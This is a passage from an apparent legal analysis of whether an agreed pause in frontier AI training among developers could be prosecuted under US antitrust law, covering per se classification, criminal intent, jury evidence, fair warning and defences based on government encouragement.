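So if a pause belongs in a per se category, evidence that it was wise or even necessary will not exempt it, and the developers would have to argue that it never belonged there. The lawyers withheld their services until the customer paid more, which the Court regarded as a form of price-fixing. Developers would be withholding models until the models passed a test, and no price would be involved. That seems to me a real difference in the type of restraint, apart from the nobler motive. The argument would be weaker if the developers also expected the pause to let them raise subscription prices or spend less on chips.

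An agreement can avoid the per se rule and still be illegal, as *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) shows. A group of dentists refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients care they needed. The Court declined to use the per se rule, saying it had been slow to apply it to professional rules or to practices whose economic effect was not immediately obvious. But it had little trouble finding the agreement illegal under the rule of reason, and it relied on *Professional Engineers* to reject the argument about patient care. I think a civil case against a safety pause is fairly likely to end the same way.

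Courts sometimes call this shortened form of the rule of reason a "quick look". In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a dentists' association restricted advertisements that promised low fees or high quality, and the FTC found the restrictions illegal after a brief analysis. The Supreme Court sent the case back, five to four. It reasoned that patients cannot easily judge dental work, so limits on misleading advertisements might have helped competition, and the restrictions needed a closer look. The association eventually won.

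The dentists did better than the engineers because they framed their justification in terms of competition. Developers could similarly argue that customers can't tell which models are dangerous, and that common tests would let them choose better. This is a good argument for testing models and publishing the results, but it doesn't explain why everybody must stop training.

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe builds on these cases to consider a professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, that would forbid its members to build unsafe AI. O'Keefe argues that a court would apply the rule of reason only if the ban came from such a body, had no direct effect on price or the level of output, and addressed a market failure, such as clients knowing less than professionals do. O'Keefe claims only that there is a colorable argument for applying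 the rule of reason, and does not predict that the ban would survive it.

A pause among four companies does not fit O'Keefe's idea well, because a general halt directly affects the level of output and a pact between chief executives is not a professional code. AI researchers also have no equivalent of a medical licence to lose. A code of ethics written by people like those who signed the July letter, which bound them as individuals, would be closer to what O'Keefe has in mind.

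### Ancillary restraints and the common auditor

Someone who buys a bakery will often insist that the seller not open another one across the street. That promise limits competition, but without it the buyer might not pay much for the shop. Courts call it an ancillary restraint, meaning one reasonably needed for a legitimate joint activity or transaction, and judge it under the rule of reason. A naked restraint does nothing except limit competition. The distinction goes back to an 1898 opinion by William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge and later president.

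In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), an appliance dealer and a seller of building supplies agreed to share a new building near Chicago, and each promised not to sell the other's main products. Such promises would normally look like a per se illegal division of the market. The Seventh Circuit applied the rule of reason because the promises had helped make the shared building possible. Neither company wanted to attract shoppers for a neighbour that would then undercut it.

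In an auditor-run pause, the legitimate joint activity would be the testing programme. Some of its promises would easily count as ancillary. For example, the auditor may need a developer to stop changing a model during tests and to keep the test questions secret. Developers B and C's promise to stop training when developer A's model fails is harder to defend as ancillary, because the auditor can test A's model while B and C keep training. The doctrine expects a restraint to serve the legitimate joint activity, but here both the promise and the testing serve the pause.

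The developers' best response is about getting everyone to join. A company might refuse to show a common auditor its most dangerous model if a bad result meant that it had to stop alone while its rivals overtook it. The promise to stop together would then be the price of having the programme at all, much like the promises in *Polk Bros.* The trouble is that developers already submit to outside testing without any such promise. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do. A prosecutor would certainly point this out. (The 2025 exercise did not cover unreleased models, so the developers could say that deeper testing requires more.)

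A shorter hold would be easier to defend. The delay would have an obvious connection to the testing if B and C agreed to wait a few weeks while the auditor ran the same test on their own similar models, but not if they agreed to wait until A had repaired its model. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion could support a colorable argument for the rule of reason. Those features would help show that the programme is genuine, but I don't think they show that B and C need to stop.

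Developers also have little official guidance about where the line falls. In December 2024, the Division and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The American Antitrust Institute has asked the agencies to clarify how they apply the ancillary restraints doctrine (AAI 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants them to restore the old safe harbour for collaborations with no more than 20% of any affected market. That safe harbour would not have protected a frontier pause, because the leading developers' combined market share is much too large and because it excluded per se illegal agreements.

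### The research joint venture law

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, a 1984 research law that Congress later expanded, protects some joint research from the per se rule by requiring courts to judge covered joint ventures by their reasonableness. This requirement applies to any action under the antitrust laws, which seems broad enough to include a prosecution. Companies that promptly notify the Division and the FTC can also limit their liability in civil suits to actual damages instead of triple damages.

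A covered venture can do basic research, test engineering techniques, build and test prototypes, and exchange research information. Developers could use such a venture to study how to make models safer or to build a shared set of tests.

But a pause closely fits the Act's exclusions. The Act does not protect a venture when it restricts its members' participation in other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent misappropriation of the venture's information or results. It also excludes most agreements that restrict what members sell outside the venture. So the Act would protect joint safety research by four developers, but not their promise to stop training their own models in the meantime.

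The developers could try to bring the promise under the narrow exception. If they pooled sensitive findings about how a model acquires a dangerous skill, and each agreed not to use the findings to train its own models, that agreement would plausibly prevent misappropriation. But it would not justify a ban on training that did not use the findings.

Felstead suggests that a mutual auditor might count as a standard-setting authority, since Congress extended the Act to standards organizations in 2004. To qualify, an organization needs open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal. Qualifying would probably help the auditor more than the developers, because the definition expressly excludes participating companies. The developers could still face the per se rule even if the auditor escaped it.

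Courts would classify a pause that falls outside the Act as if the Act did not exist, so falling outside it does not make the pause illegal. Still, a prosecutor could point out that when Congress chose which research agreements to protect, it specifically left out those in which rivals limit one another's independent research.

### Where the experts disagree

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), a survey that published antitrust experts' answers without names, asked how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One said general rule of reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, and another thought a standard-setting organization might be enough.

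A third respondent objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all. That person thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, and worried that if agencies accept one goal unrelated to competition, they will soon be asked to accept many. By contrast, one respondent wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

The respondents who were comfortable with existing law seem to assume that the rule of reason would apply. That assumption is safe for joint testing but disputed for a halt, and Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement risks per se treatment as a naked restriction of output. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. This is compatible with Felstead's view because most collective safety work does not involve a halt.

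Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, are more optimistic about cooperation in general. They examined fourteen forms of it under European Union law, including the commitment in OpenAI's charter, and concluded that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns. They expect that any cooperation that causes legal problems in Europe is likely to cause similar ones in the United States.

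An agreement that is acceptable in Europe could still be per se illegal in America, because European law exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, and the American per se rule has no such exemption. In principle, any agreement can qualify for the European exemption. But Europe can also punish agreements that limit technical progress. A few months after Hua and Belfield published, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission said it had never before treated a restriction on technical development alone as a cartel.

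### Who classifies the pause, and when

In a criminal case, the judge decides whether the alleged restraint is per se illegal, usually when the defendants move to dismiss the indictment before trial. The judge takes the alleged facts as true but does not have to accept the prosecution's label for them. If the judge accepts the per se theory, the jury decides whether the defendants made that kind of agreement, but not whether it was reasonable. Defendants have argued that this takes the decision on part of the crime away from the jury. Courts have generally replied that the per se rule is part of the definition of the offence.

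*United States v. Brewbaker* (2023) shows how the Division can lose on classification even after winning at trial. Brent Brewbaker was an executive at Contech, which made aluminium drainage structures. Contech supplied Pomona, a North Carolina distributor, and also bid against it for state contracts. According to the indictment, Brewbaker would find out Pomona's bid and have Contech submit a higher one. Pomona usually won, and bought its aluminium from Contech.

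The Division charged this as bid-rigging, one of the standard per se offences. The trial judge refused to dismiss the charge, a jury convicted, and Brewbaker received an eighteen-month sentence. The Fourth Circuit then reversed the antitrust conviction but upheld the fraud convictions. The companies were competitors, but they were also supplier and distributor, and courts normally apply the rule of reason to agreements between a supplier and a distributor. The court held that this hybrid restraint did not fit an established per se category, because economic experience did not show that such arrangements almost always harm competition. The indictment had alleged only a per se offence, so the charge failed. The Supreme Court denied the government's request for review in 2024.

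*Brewbaker* is encouraging for developers. The scheme looked like ordinary bid-rigging to a layperson and to the trial judge. If an appeals court can find it too unfamiliar for the per se rule, an agreement to stop training after a failed safety test should have a good chance of avoiding the rule too.

The more specific argument, that an auditor-run pause is also a hybrid, is weaker. Each developer would have a contract with the auditor and an understanding with its rivals, but the developers would not supply one another, whereas Contech supplied Pomona. Prosecutors could also bring the case in California, where several leading developers are based and the Fourth Circuit's decision is not binding. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, said in *Musical Instruments* (2015) that courts should split such arrangements into their parts. Courts would then judge the contracts with the auditor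 under the rule of reason, but any agreement among the developers could still be per se illegal.

The Division would have some control over the facts the judge saw first. It could allege in the indictment that competitors agreed to stop developing and selling new models, and say as little as possible about tests or auditors. The defence would want the judge to see the whole contract. A judge who thought the classification depended on disputed facts might wait to decide it until the evidence had been presented at trial.

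I think a judge would be somewhat more likely than not to apply the per se rule to a signed agreement to halt both training and releases for six months, with no joint research attached. The parties would be direct competitors who had promised to supply less, and under *Trial Lawyers* they could not rely on their good intentions. The rule of reason seems more likely for an auditor-run pause that was limited to training and triggered by failed tests. These are guesses, since no court has ruled on anything very similar.

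The Division can usually appeal a dismissal, but it might be in a worse position if the judge kept the case and ordered a trial under the rule of reason. A judge in Utah did this in the prosecution of Kemp & Associates, a firm that finds missing heirs, which the Division had accused of dividing customers with a competitor. The Tenth Circuit held in 2018 that it had no jurisdiction to review the order at that stage. If this happened in a case about a pause, the Division would have to drop the case or try to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the world would have been better off if the developers had built the models they held back.

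## Criminal intent and fair warning when the motive is safety

Criminal liability depends heavily on intent, meaning what people knew and what they were trying to do, and much less on why they did it. Someone who robs a bank to pay for a child's operation has a good motive but still intends to rob the bank. Executives who joined a pause would say that their motive was to prevent a catastrophe, and many of them would probably be sincere. Whether that motive would help them depends on what the government must prove about their state of mind.

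### The wallboard case

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Prosecutors charged six makers of gypsum board (drywall) and several of their executives with fixing prices. The trial centred on telephone calls in which one manufacturer asked another what it was charging a particular customer. The government said the calls kept prices steady. The manufacturers said they needed the calls to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts charging customers different prices but lets a seller match a competitor's lower offer in good faith. Customers sometimes lied about such offers, and a call was a way to check.

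At trial, the judge told jurors that if the calls had the effect of raising or stabilizing prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended it. The jury convicted, but an appeals court reversed the convictions and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal. It held that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence, so the jury must find it. Jurors may infer intent from an effect on prices, but the judge cannot instruct them to presume it.

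The Court's reasons apply fairly well to AI developers. The Sherman Act does not spell out what it forbids, and illegal conduct can look much like useful cooperation. The Court worried that executives who could go to prison for an honest misjudgement would avoid useful cooperation too. Felstead says uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from working together on safety.

Prosecutors can prove intent by showing that the defendants acted with the conscious purpose of harming competition, even if no harm resulted. If harm did result, prosecutors need only show that the defendants knew it would probably follow, whether or not they wanted it.

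Under that test, the Division would have to prove purpose if it charged developers over a pause agreement they had signed but never triggered. Knowledge would be enough once they had actually paused. But purpose might not be very hard to prove, because a pause is supposed to prevent the danger by reducing training. The wallboard makers could at least say they would have been happy if their calls had no effect on prices, whereas developers could not say they hoped a pause would have no effect on training. They would have to argue that they did not expect fewer training runs to harm competition, and a judge would probably consider that argument only under the rule of reason.

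The Court also addressed good motives in a footnote. A manufacturer could sincerely want to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act and still know that its calls would steady prices. That purpose would not protect the manufacturer unless the purpose had "sufficient merit to justify a general exception" to the Sherman Act. Two months earlier, in *Professional Engineers*, the Court had refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services.

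### How little intent a per se case requires

Appeals courts have since held that in a per se case, the only intent prosecutors must prove is that the defendant meant to join the agreement. Thomas Gillen was president of Blue Coal, a Pennsylvania mining company. Representatives of the main anthracite producers met every month to recommend production quotas under a federally authorized plan. Several times a year they stayed after the official meeting and agreed on prices, and Blue Coal's sales representative reported back to Gillen. A judge sitting without a jury convicted Gillen of price-fixing eight days before the Supreme Court decided *Gypsum*.

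Gillen appealed, arguing that the judge should have made a specific finding on intent. The Third Circuit majority disagreed in *United States of America v. Thomas J. Gillen* (1979). It read *Gypsum* as a decision about borderline conduct, such as exchanging price information, and held that in price-fixing cases the government need only prove that the defendant formed or joined the conspiracy. The majority added that anyone who intends to fix prices necessarily intends to restrain trade.

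The Second Circuit gave a more practical reason in *United States v. Koppers* (1981), a case about rigged bids for road tar. The court reasoned that if prosecutors had to prove that defendants expected anticompetitive results, the trial would have to examine reasonableness, which the per se rule is meant to avoid. The Ninth Circuit took the same position in a 1991 case about billboard companies that had agreed not to compete for each other's former sites.

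Defence lawyers object that this leaves almost nothing of *Gypsum*. The Division rarely charges anything but per se offences, so an intent requirement that is minimal in those cases has little effect on prosecutions. Arlin Adams, one of the three judges in Gillen's case, largely agreed. He thought the majority had contradicted *Gypsum*, and that a defendant who asked for a jury instruction on intent was entitled to one even in a per se case.

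But Adams thought the government could easily satisfy the requirement. A defendant needed only "a rudimentary awareness of economic cause and effect", which coal executives who had met for seven years to set prices obviously had. The dispute among the judges therefore makes little practical difference for price-fixers.

It could make more difference to AI developers. The Third Circuit reasoned that price-fixers can or should be able to predict the legal consequences of what they do. That is much harder to say of developers taking part in the first joint halt in AI training. A defence lawyer could ask for the full *Gypsum* instruction on that ground, and a judge could give it without disagreeing with *Gillen*. Still, a judge who felt sure enough to call the pause per se illegal would probably also apply the per se rule on intent.

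### One agreement, two motives

Suppose the chief executives of two developers sign an agreement in January not to train any model larger than their current ones until July. They are frightened because their safety staff have warned them that the next model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Now suppose two other chief executives sign an identical agreement because each new model forces them to cut subscription prices, and they want six months without a price cut.

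In a per se trial, prosecutors would have to prove the same things about all four executives. Each knew that a competitor was making the same commitment, understood roughly what it required, and joined voluntarily. All four also knew that customers would have to wait for better models, so the result would probably be the same under *Gypsum*'s knowledge test.

The motives would matter more to classification, charging and sentencing than to the elements of the crime. Messages about subscription prices would make the second agreement look like an ordinary cartel, so a judge could classify it more easily and the Division would be more inclined to charge it. If a jury convicted all four, the judge could give shorter sentences to the two who acted out of fear, because federal law requires judges to consider the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's character.

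Real executives might well want a pause both to prevent a disaster and to save a lot of money on chips. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in *Washington Monthly*, calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A prosecutor who agreed would not have to prove that the request was a ruse.

An executive's liability depends more on their role in the agreement than on their reason for it. Gillen took part in at least one meeting about keeping coal prices steady, but left the regular price talks to Blue Coal's sales representative. The Third Circuit held that a company president who knows about price-fixing and does nothing to stop it cannot avoid liability by leaving the details to subordinates. The same would presumably apply to an AI company's chief executive who left the negotiations to the policy staff and approved the result. A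 lawyer's opinion that the pause was legal would probably not be a defence either, because the government does not have to prove that the defendant knew the agreement was illegal.

Executives can limit their liability by withdrawing from the pause. Under *Gypsum*, a conspirator withdraws by acting against the conspiracy's aim and communicating this in a way reasonably likely to reach the others. A developer that announced it was resuming training would easily meet that test. Withdrawal mainly starts the five-year limitation period and ends responsibility for what the others do next. Prosecutors could still bring charges over the original agreement within that period.

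### Whether jurors would hear about the danger

A recent case in the federal court where *Buist* is pending suggests that a judge would exclude much of the safety evidence. Javier Sanchez and others bought foreclosed properties at auctions in two counties near San Francisco after the financial crisis. They agreed not to bid against each other and held private auctions among themselves. The Division charged them with bid-rigging.

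The defendants did not deny coordinating their bids. According to their lawyers' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Riordan, Sampsell-Jones and colleagues, 2019), they wanted to show that outsiders could not have taken part in the auctions any other way. The banks selling the properties also bought about 85% of them, and told other bidders almost nothing about tenants, damage or unpaid taxes. A defence expert had found that prices fell after the government broke up the scheme.

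The judge did not let the jury consider any of this as a justification and barred the defence from arguing in closing that the agreement was reasonable or harmless. The jurors heard that if the government proved the elements of the offence, they "need not be concerned with" whether the agreement was reasonable or what justified it. They convicted on all counts. The three men who later petitioned the Supreme Court received sentences of eighteen to thirty months.

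A judge who applied the per se rule to a pause would therefore probably exclude expert testimony that frontier AI is dangerous and that stopping was wise. Judges can exclude evidence that is irrelevant, or that would confuse or inflame jurors much more than it would help them. They also generally exclude evidence whose only use is to persuade jurors to acquit despite the law.

Some of the safety evidence would be admitted anyway. Prosecutors could hardly prove a signed pause without showing the jury the document, which would presumably explain its purpose. Developers that denied agreeing could show that each had its own reason to stop, most obviously the danger. The safety evidence would therefore be most clearly admissible for developers that denied making an agreement, and least clearly for those that had published theirs.

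The judge's definition of the offence could also make evidence of the developers' motives admissible. In a 2022 no-poach trial in Colorado, the judge required the government to prove that the defendants intended to allocate the market, not just that they had agreed not to solicit each other's employees. If a judge required proof that developers had paused *in order to* suppress competition, their real reasons would be directly relevant.

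Developers might also claim necessity, the defence that a person broke the law to avoid a greater harm. In a 2001 case about a cannabis cooperative, the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognize this defence when Congress has not provided for it. The Ninth Circuit requires an imminent harm and no legal alternative, and a judge can keep the defence from the jury if there is too little evidence of either. Each developer could legally have paused on its own or asked Congress for a law. Developers would reply that pausing alone does little good, but they would struggle to win with that argument unless the disaster was very close.

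### The argument that per se rules bypass the jury

Sanchez and two of the others argued on appeal that the judge had kept the jury from deciding an element of the offence. They reasoned that because Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints, unreasonableness must be an element. The Constitution requires a jury to find every element beyond reasonable doubt, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down instructions that tell jurors to presume one. In 1995, for example, it held that jurors, not the judge, must decide whether a false statement was material. The Court has also explicitly described the per se rule as a conclusive presumption that a restraint is unreasonable.

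Appeals courts have answered this question in two ways. The Ninth Circuit held in 1972 that the per se rule is part of the definition of the crime, and that prosecutors must prove unreasonableness only when no per se violation has occurred. The Seventh Circuit similarly said that courts should read the Sherman Act as if it expressly outlawed agreements to rig bids. The Second Circuit instead held that unreasonableness is not part of the statutory offence, and the Third and Eleventh followed it, according to Riordan and colleagues.

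In *United States v. Javier Sanchez* (2019), the Ninth Circuit followed its 1972 decision. It considered the later decisions on presumptions irrelevant because it had already held that the per se rule was not a presumption. One judge had seemed sympathetic to the defendants at oral argument. *In the Clash Between the Venerable Per Se Rule and the Constitution*, a law journal article, quotes the judge as saying that it would probably take the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to resolve the question. On 13 January 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as SCOTUSblog's *Sanchez v. United States* records. The former head of the tuna company Bumble Bee later raised the same question at the Supreme Court, also without success.

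The argument that the per se rule is a definition is partly convincing. Judges always tell juries what a crime consists of, and no one expects a burglary jury to decide whether burglary is bad. But Congress wrote the definition of burglary, while judges wrote the per se categories and have changed them over the years. In a supporting brief, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2019) objected that a person's punishment should not depend on which agreements judges currently consider risky enough to condemn automatically.

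That objection would have more force in a case about a pause. In Sanchez, everybody agreed that bid-rigging was a per se category, but the jury still had to decide whether the defendants had rigged bids. If developers had signed and published a pause agreement, the jury would have very little left to decide once the judge had ruled it per se illegal.

Winston & Strawn's *Is it per se unconstitutional to apply the per se rule* pointed out that the Sanchez defendants could not show a disagreement among the appeals courts, which the Supreme Court usually looks for when choosing cases. But the Court has continued to expand the jury's role. In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), it held that a jury must decide whether a defendant's earlier crimes took place on separate occasions, a question that judges had long decided at sentencing. The Court might finally consider the per se rule in a case over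 an AI pause, but only after the executives had been convicted.

### Fair warning

The oldest version of the fairness argument is that the whole statute is too vague to support a criminal charge. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Prosecutors had accused turpentine dealers of trying to ruin competitors with tactics that included false market reports and attempted bribery. The dealers argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that in many areas of law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. For example, a driver who kills someone may be guilty of murder, manslaughter, or nothing, depending on how dangerous the driving was.

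The dealers still won, because the judge's instructions would have let the jury convict them for cheating on the grading of rosin alone. Holmes was writing about a misdemeanour that carried what he called "a fine or a short imprisonment", and the maximum is now ten years. But the Court quoted his point about matters of degree with approval in 2015, and a challenge to Section 1 as a whole would almost certainly fail.

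Developers would do better to argue that the law gave no warning about *their* kind of agreement. One way to do this is to invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about the scope of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Gypsum* as one reason for requiring intent. Senator John Sherman, for whom the Act is named, said in 1890 that courts would read the criminal part of an earlier draft strictly and the civil part generously.

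In the Sherman Act as Congress passed it, the same words create both civil and criminal liability. The Supreme Court has said that a statute with both civil and criminal applications must mean the same thing in each. A judge who used the rule of lenity to keep pauses out of the per se category would therefore also change civil antitrust law. The judge might be reluctant to do so if the ordinary precedents on which agreements are per se illegal could produce the same result.

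The other form of the argument comes from *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). In 1960 two Black students sat down in the whites-only restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore. Police arrested them after they refused the manager's request to leave. The state's trespass law covered people who entered after receiving notice to keep out, and the students had received none. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the law to cover people who stayed after being told to leave. The Supreme Court reversed because due process bars courts from unforeseeably expanding a criminal law and applying the new reading to past conduct.

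*United States v. Lanier* (1997) limits that principle. A Tennessee judge, David Lanier, had sexually assaulted women in his chambers, and a federal jury convicted him of violating their constitutional rights. An appeals court set the convictions aside because the Supreme Court had never recognized the right in a case with very similar facts. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, holding that prosecutors do not need such a case as long as existing law made it reasonably clear that the conduct was criminal.

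A pause prosecution would not be unfair simply because it was the first. Judges rejected that argument in the first wage-fixing and no-poach prosecutions. The government also would not need an earlier criminal case to show fair notice. When the wallboard makers claimed they lacked it, the Supreme Court answered by citing civil decisions, mainly a 1969 case about cardboard box makers. Prosecutors could similarly cite the civil cases that condemn agreements to limit output.

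If developers had agreed to release no new models for six months, those cases would probably be warning enough. Fair warning would be more doubtful for an agreement that restricted only research, because a prosecutor would have to persuade the judge that training a model counts as output, or that slowing innovation belongs in its own per se category. The second theory looks much like the kind of expansion *Bouie* forbids. A judge who found the question that difficult would probably dismiss the per se charge on ordinary antitrust grounds without reaching the constitutional question.

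The first developers to pause could argue most credibly that they lacked fair warning. If the judge in *Buist* ruled that slowing AI development by agreement is per se illegal, anyone who signed a similar agreement afterwards would have had a clear warning. The Division reasoned this way in its 1955 guidelines, which *Gypsum* quotes. Under those guidelines, it could seek an indictment when defendants knew that a court had already found similar practices illegal in a civil suit against someone else.

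### Asking for a waiver first

Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver is lawful in itself, since the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. But a judge may admit such a request as evidence of what the companies meant to do. Stan reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs cite the request as evidence of awareness of antitrust risk, and going ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

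A prosecutor would not strictly need evidence that the developers knew a pause might be illegal, because a developer that had never heard of Section 1 could commit the same crime. But such evidence may matter to jurors. MLex's *Juries in US criminal antitrust cases want to see intent* reports a Justice Department litigation director as saying that the government need not prove consciousness of guilt, but that the jury wants to know about it. Prosecutors could tell jurors that the companies asked for permission because they knew they needed it, then went ahead without it.

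The defence would reply that people planning a crime rarely publish an essay asking the government to make it legal. People also ask for permission when the law is unclear, and asking for protection for certain safety conversations, as Amodei did, does not amount to admitting that a halt would be a felony. The request has little bearing on fair warning, which depends on what the statute and the cases had made clear, not on what Amodei suspected.

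The government's response to a request for an exemption may matter more than the request itself. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging." The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These remarks do not make a pause illegal, but developers that went ahead after hearing them would find it much harder to present the request as an act of good faith.

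Prosecutors would also take a risk by using the request. When one side shows the jury part of a statement, the other side can usually insist on any other part the jury needs to understand it fairly. Amodei explained at length in the essay why AI development should slow down, and the defence would want the jury to read that explanation. In a per se trial, prosecutors would be trying to keep that subject out, so they might do better to rely on the signed agreement and not use the essay.

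## When officials encourage, tolerate or approve the pause

Huamani reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the developers "or at least enable" them. If officials did so and a pause followed, executives on trial would certainly argue that the government had wanted it. How much that argument helped them would depend on which officials had spoken, what they had said, and what legal power they had used. An official who praises a pause, or doesn't object to one, gives the developers almost no protection against a criminal charge, while a statute ordering them to pause would protect them almost completely.

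### The oil companies and their dancing partners

The leading case on official encouragement arose after the government asked the oil industry for help. In the early 1930s a huge new oilfield in East Texas flooded the market, and crude oil at one point sold for 10 to 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners had little storage, so they sold their gasoline at whatever price they could get. In 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let an industry write its own code of conduct. If the president approved the code, actions that complied with it were exempt from antitrust law. The Secretary of the Interior administered the oil code and told an industry committee that its task was to stabilize the industry "upon a profitable basis".

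In July 1934 the Secretary wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum, "requesting and authorizing" him to set up local committees to end price wars. Federal officials worked closely with these committees. Early in 1935 some of the same people went further. The major oil companies agreed, without signing a contract, to buy up the surplus gasoline of about 17 small refiners, and each major chose one or more of them as its "dancing partner". The majors bought 757 tank cars of gasoline in the first month and continued the programme for about a year.

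Officials had formally approved four earlier buying programmes under the code, but nobody obtained approval for this one. The companies kept buying after the Recovery Act expired in June 1935.

A grand jury indicted 27 companies and 56 individuals in December 1936. After a trial of three and a half months, a jury convicted 16 companies and 30 individuals, but the judge later cleared many of them or ordered new trials. The remaining 12 companies were fined $5,000 each, and the remaining five individuals $1,000 each. An appeals court reversed these convictions, but the Supreme Court reinstated them in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

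The Court rejected the defence of official approval because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure. Government employees might have "winked at" or "tacitly approved" the conduct, but that gave the companies no immunity. Otherwise "virtual volunteers" would set national policy instead of Congress and those to whom it had delegated authority. Even formal approval would have stopped protecting the companies when the Recovery Act ended, because a continuing conspiracy is "in effect renewed during each day of its continuance". The Court also held that the trial judge rightly excluded evidence of official encouragement that the companies had offered to show their good purpose.

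This is a bad precedent for a government-convened pause. Arnott had a letter from a cabinet secretary, which is more than any AI developer is known to have. But the letter concerned retail price wars, and the companies then did something the Secretary had not described. AI developers could easily do the same, for example by agreeing to a six-month ban on new models, with penalties for cheating, when an official had only said in a speech that they should slow down.

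Developers could reply that *Socony-Vacuum* was about price-fixing and that a pause should be judged under the rule of reason, where evidence of what officials wanted might help explain the pause.

Claiming government approval can also backfire before a jury. The prosecutors in *Socony-Vacuum* told jurors that the highest officials in the government wanted a conviction. The Supreme Court excused this partly because the defendants had claimed government approval. A developer that told jurors the White House had favoured a pause might similarly allow prosecutors to cite officials' 2026 statements about it, many of which were hostile.

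### When an official says it is legal

The Supreme Court later recognized a defence for people whom officials have actively misled about the law. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission on subversive activities told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, though an Ohio immunity law had taken that right away. The state convicted the witnesses of contempt for refusing. The Supreme Court held that these convictions violated due process.

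In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the police chief of Baton Rouge told civil rights demonstrators that they could gather across the street from the courthouse, and the state then convicted their leader of demonstrating "near" a courthouse. The Court reversed that conviction as well.

*United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) extended the principle to business regulation. Prosecutors had charged the company under an 1899 law with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, had long suggested in its regulations that it covered only waste that got in the way of ships. The Supreme Court agreed with prosecutors that the law covered other waste too, but held that the company must have a chance to show that the regulations had misled it.

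Lower courts usually call this defence entrapment by estoppel. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant must show five things:

- The official had authority to give the advice.
- The official knew all the relevant facts.
- The official affirmatively said that the conduct was lawful.
- The defendant relied on that statement.
- It was reasonable to rely on it.

The most disputed issue would probably be whether the official had authority over the prosecution. For a federal antitrust crime, the obvious person to ask is the head of the Antitrust Division. Senators, Commerce Department officials and the FTC's chair have no power over these prosecutions, so it is doubtful that an assurance from any of them would protect the developers.

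If a president told four chief executives in writing that a specific pause was lawful, a court would be very unlikely to uphold their convictions. A case from the Nixon years is a partial precedent. Two men broke into a psychiatrist's office for a White House aide who they believed had the necessary authority, and a federal appeals court overturned their convictions in 1976. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, so the decision offers only weak support for developers who join a pause.

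President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may be the body most likely to host talks about a pause in 2026. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the task force's leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three vice chairs: a Defense Department undersecretary, the head of the federal personnel office and the chair of the FTC. None of them runs the Antitrust Division. Developers that paused at the task force's urging would be in much the same position as Arnott.

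The other elements are also hard to meet. An official who says "We welcome responsible pacing" has encouraged developers but has not told them that a particular agreement is legal. An official who heard about a joint testing programme, but not about the clause that stops everyone's training when one model fails, did not know the relevant facts. A developer would also find it hard to show that its reliance was reasonable if its own lawyers had advised that the pause needed an exemption and the official's reply did not address that issue.

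The oil companies could not have used this defence, since their case came 19 years before *Raley*. It would probably have failed anyway, because nobody in authority had told them the buying programme was legal.

### Asking for a law and pausing in the meantime

Rival companies may lawfully lobby together for a law that would suppress competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws meant to hurt their competitors in trucking, and had concealed their role in the campaign. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to persuade the legislature or the executive. It confirmed this four years later in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, where coal companies and a union had lobbied the Secretary of Labor. The rule, known as *Noerr-Pennington*, has an exception for shams,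 such as a lawsuit that the plaintiff doesn't expect to win and files only to burden a competitor.

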